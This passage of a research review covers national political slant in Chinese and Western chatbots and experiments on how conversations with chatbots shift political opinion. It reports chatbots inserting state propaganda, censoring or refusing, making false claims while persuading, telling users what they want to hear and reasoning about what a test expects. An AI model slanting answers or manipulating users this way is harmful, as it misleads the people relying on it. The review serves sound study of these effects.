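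NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reached a different conclusion two months earlier. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for ten Western chatbots. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to respond, which NewsGuard counts as a failure to debunk. The 53 percent therefore doesn't mean that they repeated the false claims more than half the time. This way of counting refusals may explain part of the disagreement, as may the filters in Chinese companies' own apps.

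A third audit, by the German AI developer Aleph Alpha, had results between those of the other two. It tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), an article on a Czech technology site. The models gave balanced answers in 17 to 41 percent of cases. In the rest, they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer.

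The language of the question changes these results. In the Vals AI audit, most models gave answers friendlier to China in simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, and the differences were much larger in Chinese models than in American ones. Ozerov suspected that models use the language as a clue to what kind of answer the user expects. To test this, Vals AI told models that they were working inside a company in a particular country. Models generally became less pro-China when told the company was American, and some became friendlier to China when told it was in mainland China. The only other locations tested were Russia and Taiwan, so the audit doesn't show how a model would answer if told that its user was in Kenya.

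### Chinese positions in answers about other countries

These audits all asked about China or subjects sensitive to it, whereas CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) examined how Chinese models describe the rest of the world. CEIAS, a think tank in Bratislava, wrote 40 questions that could apply to any country, on subjects from cuisine to police surveillance. In April 2026 it asked DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 these questions about 36 countries and Taiwan. The models gave 5,760 answers in English about the countries and another 160 about Taiwan. CEIAS then repeated the test in Mandarin.

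Anthropic's Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer got 0 if it stayed on the country in question or mentioned China only where relevant, 1 if it made a mild, unnecessary reference to China, 2 if material about China displaced much of the answer, and 3 if it barely addressed the country and resembled official Chinese rhetoric. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi wrote one sentence about Australia and then turned to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party.

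In the English test, 551 answers scored 2 or 3, a little under a tenth of the total. These were concentrated in subjects such as human rights, protest and political opposition. Questions about food, geography and most economic subjects produced ordinary answers. On sensitive topics, Kimi switched to official messages in about one answer in three and DeepSeek in about one in four. How friendly the country was with China made no difference. On the ten worst topics, the share of answers scoring 2 or 3 was as follows:

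| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

These results widen the range of questions that could affect a user's view of China. The student in Nairobi may never ask about Xinjiang, but she might well ask about opposition parties or police surveillance in Kenya. The reply might not help China, since a paragraph about a "community with a shared future for mankind" could easily look like a malfunction in an answer about Kenyan politics. CEIAS did not collect readers' reactions, so its results don't show whether such replies improve their view of China.

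The experiment also has technical limits. CEIAS asked each question once in each language. It reached the models through OpenRouter, which may pass a request to any of several hosting companies, and these may add their own instructions or run altered versions of the models. The rates therefore describe what an OpenRouter customer might have seen that month. CEIAS warns that the developers' own apps may respond differently.

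Harmless questions generally got ordinary answers, except when they were about Taiwan. By CEIAS's measure, 81 percent of the 160 English answers about Taiwan were significantly censored. When asked about Taiwanese food, Qwen first called the island an inalienable part of China, then described its cooking as part of Chinese cuisine.

In the Vals AI audit, some models, including OpenAI's newest image model, also inserted official wording into routine tasks unrelated to politics. They used Chinese government terms implying that Taiwan belongs to China. Someone who asks for a shipping form or a labeled map may pass the wording on without noticing it. The user's own opinion may not change, but colleagues and customers will attribute the text to the user.

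### Evidence of American slant

*Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, is the clearest test of whether all models, including American ones, favor their home country. In thousands of surveys over three days in March 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o, xAI's Grok, DeepSeek and France's Mistral rated leaders and countries from 1 (very unfavorable) to 5 (very favorable).

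All four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy positively, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump negatively. Every model except DeepSeek also rated Xi Jinping negatively. But DeepSeek rated Macron above Xi, put Xi slightly below neutral on human rights, and rated Taiwan and Japan highest among the places tested. DeepSeek therefore favored China more than the other models did, but its ratings still favored several Western leaders. Mistral rated Macron no more favorably than the other models did. The American models' negative ratings of Trump, who was president at the time, don't suggest a bias toward the US government either.

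Other experiments do find Western models favoring Western governments. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked models to score the same economic and security policies, varying only who supported them. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini scored a policy substantially lower when China or Russia supported it than when the United States or the European Union did. DeepSeek mostly didn't, but when Chupilkin also asked for a short justification, it too scored policies sharply lower if China or Russia supported them.

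In their justifications, the models often treated Western support as a sign of credibility and Chinese or Russian support as a warning about surveillance or sovereignty. Some of that could be reasonable, since a data-sharing agreement may carry different risks depending on which governments back it. But a user in Brazil who asks a model to assess a Chinese trade proposal would get a lower score partly because the proposal is Chinese, while an American user asking about an American proposal would not get the same warning.

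In a similar experiment, Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 short texts. Each model's agreement fell when the researchers attributed the same texts to "a person from China", and DeepSeek's fell most. On international politics, it dropped by 24 percentage points compared with unattributed texts. Such penalties are easy to misread as prejudice against Chinese people. In one case, the lower score reflected Beijing's position. DeepSeek agreed 85 percent with an argument for Taiwan's independence when it came from "a person" but 0 percent when it came from a Chinese person, reasoning that a Chinese person ought to support the One-China principle.

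Post-training may also make a model more favorable to its developer's country. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared open-weight models from seven companies before and after post-training by having them choose between countries in matched scenarios. Six of the seven became more favorable to the developer's country or region. Mistral's model favored France only when the prompt was in French. A model that shifted this way may still not favor its developer's country overall if it strongly favored other countries before post-training.

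*PowerBench* (2026) found no such home advantage. It tested 24 models on requests for help shifting power from one country's side to another's, then swapped the sides. Overall, the models protected American targets least, and American and Chinese models both tilted against the United States. A model could still refuse fewer plans aimed at America and describe America more warmly, because helping with a task is different from describing a country.

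The broadest evidence that models have an American outlook concerns moral values. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models a questionnaire about moral priorities and 19 World Values Survey items on whether acts such as divorce or the death penalty can be justified. They compared the answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people, and all 20 models answered more like the Americans.

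Chinese models resembled American respondents only slightly less than other models did. Asking in Chinese or telling the model that it was Chinese also reduced the resemblance only slightly. On the World Values Survey, much of the difference came from a few items. The models and the American respondents found homosexuality and casual sex more acceptable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment less acceptable. Haslett and colleagues think English training text and Western post-training methods are likely causes, and suggest that AI may spread American liberal norms even through Chinese products.

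But people can share these values without liking the United States. Many accept divorce but distrust the US government, and a chatbot can answer like an American on corporal punishment while condemning American foreign policy. The finding suggests one way chatbots could have cultural influence, but it doesn't measure national slant as defined here.

The evidence on American slant is thinner than the evidence on Chinese slant because auditors have mostly asked about China. Pan and Xu, Vals AI, CEIAS and NewsGuard all measured censorship or agreement with Beijing. None of them ran a matching test with disputed claims by the American government, for example about civilian deaths in its wars or the legality of its sanctions. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger compare American and Chinese models on issues concerning both countries, in English and Chinese, and note that little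 other research has done so.

### Audits by the American government

Governments also decide which models get audited. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency. President Trump's AI plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. Its duties also include looking for foreign influence in what the government calls adversaries' systems. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it proved that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

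CAISI's measurements can be accurate even though the government has an interest in the outcome, and some of them don't suit that message. Its November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking found that the model agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI called the model "relatively uncensored" in the last three languages. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier DeepSeek scores because CAISI had since expanded its list of questions.

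The larger problem is that the score counts only agreement with Communist Party talking points, so a model that repeated every White House talking point could still score zero. The State and Commerce Departments have together also tested how closely Chinese models' answers follow Beijing's line, according to Profit by Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models*. CAISI has not checked every major Chinese model for agreement with that line. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the model's abilities and security but has no section on political answers.

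### How much depends on the audit

Most auditors choose sensitive questions, so their percentages overstate how often an ordinary user would get slanted answers. To get a broader set, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, turned 1,200 news stories, on subjects from sports to diplomacy, into general questions with no names or places, such as how layoffs affect society. They put the questions to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in three written forms. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o labeled as Chinese propaganda or as anti-American.

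| Language | Propaganda, DeepSeek | Propaganda, OpenAI | Anti-American, DeepSeek | Anti-American, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 6.8% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Traditional Chinese | 2.4% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 0% |
| English | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0% |

Even in simplified Chinese, GPT-4o labeled fewer than one answer in ten as containing propaganda. The rate was much higher for questions about international relations, at 23 percent for DeepSeek and 17 percent for OpenAI's model. In English the rate fell almost to zero, which is relevant to the student in Nairobi if she writes in English. The CEIAS test found higher rates in English, but its questions named countries and were directly about their politics, so the two results don't conflict.

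Huang and colleagues, who worked at Taiwan AI Labs and Taiwan's National Defense University, told GPT-4o to label an answer propaganda if it showed even a weak sign of it on any of five measures. One person checked a small sample of the labels, so the two-point gap between DeepSeek and OpenAI's model in simplified Chinese may be partly scoring error. The gap in anti-American answers is more convincing, because GPT-4o found no such answers from OpenAI's model. The questions were also based on news topics, which aren't a sample of what people ask chatbots.

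Vals AI's Western benchmark openly uses a liberal-democratic standard to decide which answers describe China's government positively. A score of zero on that scale doesn't mean that an answer is accurate. An answer that correctly credits China with a huge reduction in poverty could count as pro-China because it agrees with an official narrative, while one that correctly describes mass detention in Xinjiang counts as critical. A completely truthful model's score could therefore fall anywhere on the scale, depending on which questions the auditor picked. The gap between Qwen and GPT-6 shows that they describe China differently, but finding out which is more accurate requires checking their claims one by one.

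The answer format also affects results. When Vals AI forced models to reply only yes or no, some results changed substantially, and models more often reasoned about what the test expected of them. In Chupilkin's experiment, having to explain its scores led DeepSeek to change them. In the Harvard audit, DeepSeek gave Xi moderate ratings overall, but when asked to justify a rating, it once wrote, "We resolutely support President Xi Jinping's leadership." A researcher who collected only ratings would have missed that statement, though users in ordinary conversation are more likely to see a statement like it than a numerical rating.

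Results also go out of date quickly, and one model's result is a poor guide to the same company's next model. DeepSeek R1, from January 2025, ranked as the most pro-China model in the Vals AI audit, four places above the company's newer V4.1 Flash. In the CEIAS experiment, Qwen 3.5 gave way to official messages far less often than Kimi or DeepSeek. Six months later, Qwen3.8 Max ranked as the second most pro-China model in the Vals AI audit, ahead of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Alibaba may have changed Qwen between versions. The two audits also asked about different things, and Qwen may stay on topic when asked about Kenya but take Beijing's side when asked about China.

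## How far a conversation with a chatbot moves political opinion

Several large experiments have tested how far talking to a chatbot changes people's political opinions. Most test *instructed persuasion*, in which the researchers tell the model to change the user's mind. A few test *uninstructed influence*, in which the model is given no persuasive goal but may still change the user's opinion. This is closer to what happens when the student in Nairobi asks DeepSeek about the news. Almost all the experiments concern domestic politics, so they give only indirect evidence about views of China or the United States.

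### Chatbots told to persuade

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, December 2025) reports experiments on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100 and explained it in writing. The researchers gave each explanation to a chatbot, which they had randomly assigned to argue for one of the two candidates. After about six minutes of conversation, people rated their preference again. Trump supporters who had talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points toward her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Harris supporters moved a little over two points toward Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political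 beliefs*.

The effects were larger among the roughly 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that opposition voters shifted by 10 points or more in many cases. Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. The table shows how much more often people chose a candidate after talking to that candidate's chatbot than after talking to the opponent's.

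| Country | Candidate the chatbot argued for | Difference in voting intention |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 points |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 points |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 points |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 points |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 points |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 points |

These differences are larger than the effect of any one chatbot, because the comparison group had just heard the opposite case. Among people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, the share intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points, less than the 3.1-point difference between the groups.

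The largest shift came in a fourth experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, with only about 500 people, according to Scientific American. Voters had probably thought much less about that measure than about Trump, which may be why their opinions shifted more.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) describes a larger study, with three experiments covering 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The chatbots moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with the control group, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The issues included foreign policy, but these averages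 combine it with subjects such as housing and health care.

A conversation with GPT-4o moved people's political opinions 41 percent further than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 percent. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. The developer's choices in post-training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also made a small open-weight Llama model about as persuasive as the earlier GPT-4o by having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies. A government or company that wanted a persuasive chatbot would therefore not need to build a leading model.

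### Dense claims, true or false

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the chatbots one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the user's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective strategy, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a chatbot told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This relationship is a correlation, because the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims.

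The Nature experiments only partly support this. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbot arguing for Poilievre to avoid facts, his gain in voting intention fell from 7.2 points to 2.5. The same instruction made no significant difference to voting intention for Carney or for either Polish candidate.

The chatbots' claims were often wrong. In the Science study, 81 percent were accurate, but accuracy fell when the most persuasive models were told to focus on facts. The newer GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 78 to 62 percent. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, note that chatbots made less reliable factual claims when supporting right-wing positions. The errors themselves didn't seem to help the chatbots persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

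Users also seem unable to notice the errors. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that how often a persuader's claims were false had almost no relation to whether people felt lied to. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. DeepSeek's false statement that Washington had acknowledged Beijing's sovereignty over Taiwan would therefore probably persuade users about as well as a true one, unless they already knew it was false.

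### Smaller and different effects

In other experiments, chatbots look less exceptional as persuaders. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared them with an ordinary campaign method. The first of its two experiments, as described in Hedrih's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (2026), had 5,150 participants. One group watched a three-minute video of a teacher giving personal reasons for supporting a pro-immigration policy. Two groups talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the same policy, posing as a human with one group and identifying itself as an AI to the other. A fourth group watched an unrelated video.

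The chatbots' ability to reply gave them no advantage over a sympathetic person on video. In the first experiment, compared with the unrelated video, the teacher and both chatbots moved opinion by about the same amount, and they still did not differ five weeks later. In the second experiment, which covered three other policies, the human videos either did slightly better than the chatbots or showed no consistent difference from them.

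Newer models have since done better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found in two experiments that seven recent models moved attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, models such as Claude Opus 4.1 were also more persuasive than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for hours and stood to win up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points, and the models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. But the models wrote 294 words per reply, nearly instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Chatbots are better suited to a typed debate than to competing with a video, which may explain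 part of the disagreement with Chen and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that chatbots were probably not yet a substantial threat to democracy, mainly because campaigns struggle to get voters to talk to one. That obstacle is much smaller for a general-purpose chatbot. The student in Nairobi opens DeepSeek every day, so no one has to persuade her to start a conversation. But she still has to raise a subject on which its answers are slanted.

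Chatbots may also be better at weakening people's views than at strengthening them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which 1,968 people had conversations with GPT-4 that were meant to strengthen their views, weaken them or cover something nonpolitical. The weakening conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs about subjects such as housing and immigration, and the effect lasted up to 21 days. The strengthening conversations had no measurable effect.

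This doesn't fit easily with the Nature study, in which people who talked to a chatbot on their own side came to prefer their candidate more strongly. But the two experiments measured different things, and a person can prefer a candidate more without being surer of any particular belief. If the result about confidence applies to views of countries, a chatbot that praises China would do little to increase the confidence of a user who already views China favorably, but might make a critic less sure. A favorability question could miss that change, because a less confident critic may still give China the same low rating.

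### What is left after weeks or months

In the Science study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, also found effects that lasted a month. Walter's two experiments used representative American samples and covered immigration policy and the war in Ukraine, one of the few foreign subjects that researchers have tested. AI reduced polarization on both, by 20 percentage points in the first experiment.

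The longest follow-up comes from the comparison with debaters, in which researchers asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14 percent of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The uncertainty around the models' 1.9 points is also wide, from 0.4 to 3.3.

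Opinion seems to return toward its starting point quickly at first and then more slowly. If 40 percent of an effect remained after one month and the loss continued at the same rate, about 1 percent would remain after five months, but 14 percent remained after five to ten months. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

The long follow-up also answers a common objection to these experiments, that people change their ratings only to please the researcher. Someone who did that in November would have little reason to remember the answer the following September. But two points is a small effect for a chatbot instructed to persuade. A single conversation about Taiwan, without that instruction, would probably have even less effect after that long. This doesn't settle whether the effects of many such conversations add up.

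### Chatbots with no persuasive goal

*DeliberationBench*, a 2026 study by Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, measured how simply discussing politics with a chatbot influences people. The researchers also asked whether this influence was good or bad. Judging it by its direction would require agreement on which policies are right, so they compared it with a process that many people accept as fair.

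That process is the deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. The organizers poll a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the proposals in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another, and then the organizers poll them again. The change on each question shows which way opinion moves when people have time and information. By DeliberationBench's standard, a chatbot's influence looks better if it moves people in the same direction as deliberation did, whether left or right.

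Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, on taxes and benefits, voting, energy and the design of chatbots. They assigned each of 4,088 Americans to one of six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed the proposals with the model. The rest, the control group, talked to it about travel.

On average, proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also did better after people discussed them with the chatbot. The travel group showed no such link, so the discussion itself caused the similarity. About 44 percent of people who discussed the proposals said doing so had changed their views.

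On a scale from 0 to 10, the average person's answer moved 0.94 points on the questions about American politics and 1.30 points on the questions about AI. These averages count movement in either direction, so if one person goes up a point and another goes down a point, the average is one point even though opinion as a whole hasn't changed. Some people also give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice. The figures therefore can't be compared directly with the 9.4 points in the Science study, which were all in the direction the chatbot argued for. Hewitt and colleagues describe their shifts as modest next to those from instructed persuasion.

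Unlike the deliberative polls, the chatbot conversations didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may give answers that users want to hear, but didn't test this. Such answers might make Kenyans who admire China a little fonder of it and Kenyans who distrust it a little less fond, without changing the average.

The six models, including DeepSeek's, had very similar effects on opinion. This offers some reassurance about American tax policy, though there was little reason to expect a Chinese slant on that subject. It is weak evidence about Taiwan or Xinjiang, which weren't among the proposals. The standard would also be harder to apply to those subjects, since organizers would have to agree on balanced briefing materials about Taiwan, and what counts as balanced is a large part of the dispute.

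In a test even closer to homework, *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's version and others read one by GPT-4o. The researchers told GPT-4o to write the default summaries as a historian and teacher, with no political slant, and to write others with a liberal or conservative slant. All the summaries were factually accurate. The readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, which the researchers scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

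| Summary | Average opinion | Effect size (*d*) compared with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, told to be liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, told to be conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved opinion by a tenth of a point, equivalent to 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect was small, and it wasn't statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives when the researchers analyzed each group separately. But unlike most other experiments, this one compared the chatbot with a realistic alternative, Wikipedia, so the tenth of a point estimates the effect of choosing the chatbot over Wikipedia.

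Shu and colleagues deliberately picked little-known events. Karell said in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) that summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably have had no effect, because people already have firm opinions about the attacks. Participants also read finished summaries instead of talking to the model, so the experiment doesn't show what effect a longer exchange would have had.

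A third experiment falls between the two kinds. Researchers gave 299 Democrats and Republicans either a neutral chatbot or one instructed to take a political side, such as by responding as a radical left-wing Democrat, without telling them it might be biased. The biased models had a viewpoint but were not told to persuade anyone, much as a Chinese model may have a viewpoint on Taiwan. A few conversations changed people's political opinions, according to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions*. However, the sample was small, and the instructed bias was much cruder than any slant ordinary post-training is likely to produce.

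### From domestic politics to views of a country

None of these experiments measured country favorability, so any conclusion about it is largely inference. People generally know less about foreign countries than about politics at home, which may make them easier to move. Several results suggest this, including the large shift on the Massachusetts ballot measure and the effect of summaries of little-known events. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, the models' lead was also larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points) than among people who knew more (5.4 points). But a larger lead over humans doesn't show that less informed people moved further overall.

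Most of the experiments asked about a specific proposal or candidate. An opinion on a proposal may change more easily than a general feeling about a country, and someone who knows little about Chinese policy may still have a settled feeling about China. The student in Nairobi might read a friendly account of a Chinese-built port and think better of the port, but rate China the same as before.

A slanted answer is also much weaker than a deliberate attempt to persuade. In the 2026 study, the models that tried to persuade made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, all chosen to support one position. A slanted answer to a homework question might make three. At the 0.3 points per claim found in the Science study, three claims would shift the student's opinion by just under one point. This estimate applies the figure well outside the experiments it came from, and it may be too low if people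 are less guarded when they aren't expecting an argument. Participants in the Nature experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would occur in real political settings (Nature Asia, 2025).

The effect of omission is harder to predict. If a chatbot describes China's internet and leaves out the Great Firewall, the user has no claim to dispute or look up. But if chatbots persuade mainly through the claims they make, an omission should do little to change an opinion she already has. It may mainly keep her from learning something that would have changed her mind, which depends on whether her usual source would have told her. The history experiment comes closest to testing this, but GPT-4o's summaries differed from Wikipedia's in tone and emphasis as well as in what they included. To isolate the effect of omission, researchers would have to remove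 a single fact from an otherwise identical answer.

The participants in these experiments came from the United States, Britain, Canada and Poland, and many were paid volunteers from online survey panels. They stayed in political conversations that most people might have left after a minute. People in other countries, such as Kenya or Brazil, may react differently to a chatbot's answer about the American or Chinese government, especially if their own government has a stake in the subject.

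## Whether knowing that a chatbot is foreign protects the user

The student in Nairobi knows that DeepSeek is Chinese, which might make her more careful about what it tells her. Research on persuasion suggests two opposite predictions. People tend to trust their own group and doubt a rival one, so if users see a chatbot as a representative of its country, an American should argue back more against a Chinese model and be less persuaded by it. But users may also see a chatbot as a tool and judge only the argument. Many people assume that machines are accurate and impartial, which psychologists call the machine heuristic, and users who assume this have little reason to care where a chatbot was built. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 291 Americans, found that people trusted a fact-checker more when its design triggered this assumption.

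### One model under two names

The most direct test is *The persuasive power of large language models*, by Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst. In April 2026, 403 American adults rated their agreement with one of two statements, either that national security requires some government surveillance or that social media makes people stupid. They then read about a new chatbot, either "DiscoveryAI" from an American company or "ZhengheAI" from a Chinese one, and debated the statement with it for three rounds. Both chatbots were OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers instructed to argue against the participant's position.

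As mentioned earlier, people moved an average of 10.4 points toward the chatbot's position. The 100-point scale had only six settings, 20 points apart, so this average could mean that about half the people moved one step and the rest didn't move. Whether the chatbot was labeled "American" or "Chinese" had no detectable effect on the size of the shift. Participants with defensive pride in their national group changed their minds less, but they resisted the "American" chatbot as much as the "Chinese" one.

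A study can miss a difference simply because it is too small, so the researchers also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference of a given size. They set the bounds at *d* = 0.28 in either direction, the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect, and ruled out anything larger. The reported *d* of 0.59 for the 10.4-point shift allows a rough conversion of this limit into points:

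$$0.28 \times \frac{10.4}{0.59} \approx 4.9.$$

The bounds therefore do not rule out that the Chinese label reduced the shift by three or four points, about a third of the total. A second statistic, the Bayes factor, favored "no difference" by about 12 to 1 overall, but by only 3.5 to 1 in the debates about surveillance, the more political topic.

The transcripts show no hidden resistance either. GPT-5.5 rated each of the participants' 1,209 messages without access to the label the writer had seen. Participants moved toward the chatbot's position and conceded points about equally often under both labels. Only ten messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin, six for the "Chinese" model and four for the "American" one.

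The label did affect trust before the conversation began. Participants rated the "Chinese" model lower on human-like trust (*d* = 0.26), which covers whether a system is honest and cares about its users, but they rated its competence the same as the "American" model's. After the debate, they rated the two about equally objective. So people had some doubts about the "Chinese" model's intentions, but these didn't noticeably change how they responded to its arguments.

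In an exploratory analysis of people who discussed surveillance with the "Chinese" model, those who thought it more competent moved further toward its position, while those who thought it more honest and caring moved less. The researchers suggest that people who believe a foreign chatbot has sincere intentions may start to wonder whose interests it serves. They found this pattern in about a quarter of the sample, after their original explanation had failed, and present it only as a hypothesis.

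### What the label experiment leaves open

The experiment tested one step of the process, whether knowing that a chatbot is foreign makes its arguments less persuasive. It didn't measure anyone's opinion of China, so it doesn't show that someone who changes her mind about surveillance also feels differently about China. It also doesn't show that Chinese models make slanted arguments or that the persuasion lasts.

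The topics also gave participants little reason to be suspicious. The Chinese government has no obvious stake in whether Americans think social media makes people stupid. An American who listens calmly to a Chinese chatbot on that subject might be far more guarded when it argues that Taiwan belongs to China. The researchers raise this possibility and add that a pushy or dishonest chatbot might also remind users where it comes from.

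Both brands were invented, so neither had a reputation, and the introduction praised each as being at the forefront of its country's technology. Someone opening DeepSeek may remember news stories about censorship, and audiences sometimes turn against state media once a label identifies it. The experiment is therefore a weak test of either reaction. Because the "Chinese" chatbot was really GPT-4o, the experiment also can't show how people respond to a Chinese model's writing.

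The study also had no group that skipped the conversation, so it is unclear how much of the 10.4 points came from the debate. Everyone started on the half of the scale opposed to the chatbot's position, so careless answers the second time would look like persuasion on average. Carelessness should be about equal under both labels, so the comparison between them is still fair. But if the debate moved people by less than 10.4 points, there was less persuasion for the label to reduce.

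The researchers excluded 40 people who couldn't recall the chatbot's name or country. Excluding them makes sense for testing the effect of knowing the origin, but everyday users are probably less aware of a chatbot's origin than the people who remained. The exclusions may also have made the groups less comparable, because 222 people remained in the Chinese-label group and only 181 in the American one.

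### Why a warning may work better than a label

A warning about political bias made a chatbot less persuasive. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants first saw one of four screens. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation. The table shows how far people moved away from the mistaken belief on a scale from 0 to 4.

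| Screen before the conversation | Average shift | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 1.20 | – |
| General notice that AI can be biased | About the same | None detected |
| Warning that ChatGPT's training data favor the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same warning, plus its chief executive's ties to the other party | 0.86 | 28% |

Democrats who saw the strongest warning read that OpenAI's Sam Altman had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund, while Republicans read about his donations to Democrats. A photograph showed Altman with Trump or with the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi. About 34 percent of people who saw no message gave up the mistaken belief completely, compared with 22 percent of those who saw the strongest warning. In the transcripts, warned participants wrote more and argued back more, so they were resisting the chatbot rather than ignoring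 it.

People who saw the warnings learned that the answers would lean against their own side. A nationality label doesn't give the direction of the bias, so someone who reads that a chatbot is Chinese still has to decide whether Beijing has a position on the subject and whether the chatbot's answers would reflect it. The general notice also left out the direction and had no detectable effect, which supports the idea that users need to know what kind of slant to look for. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst offer another explanation, that many Americans see a foreign rival as more distant than the opposing party and feel less hostile toward it.

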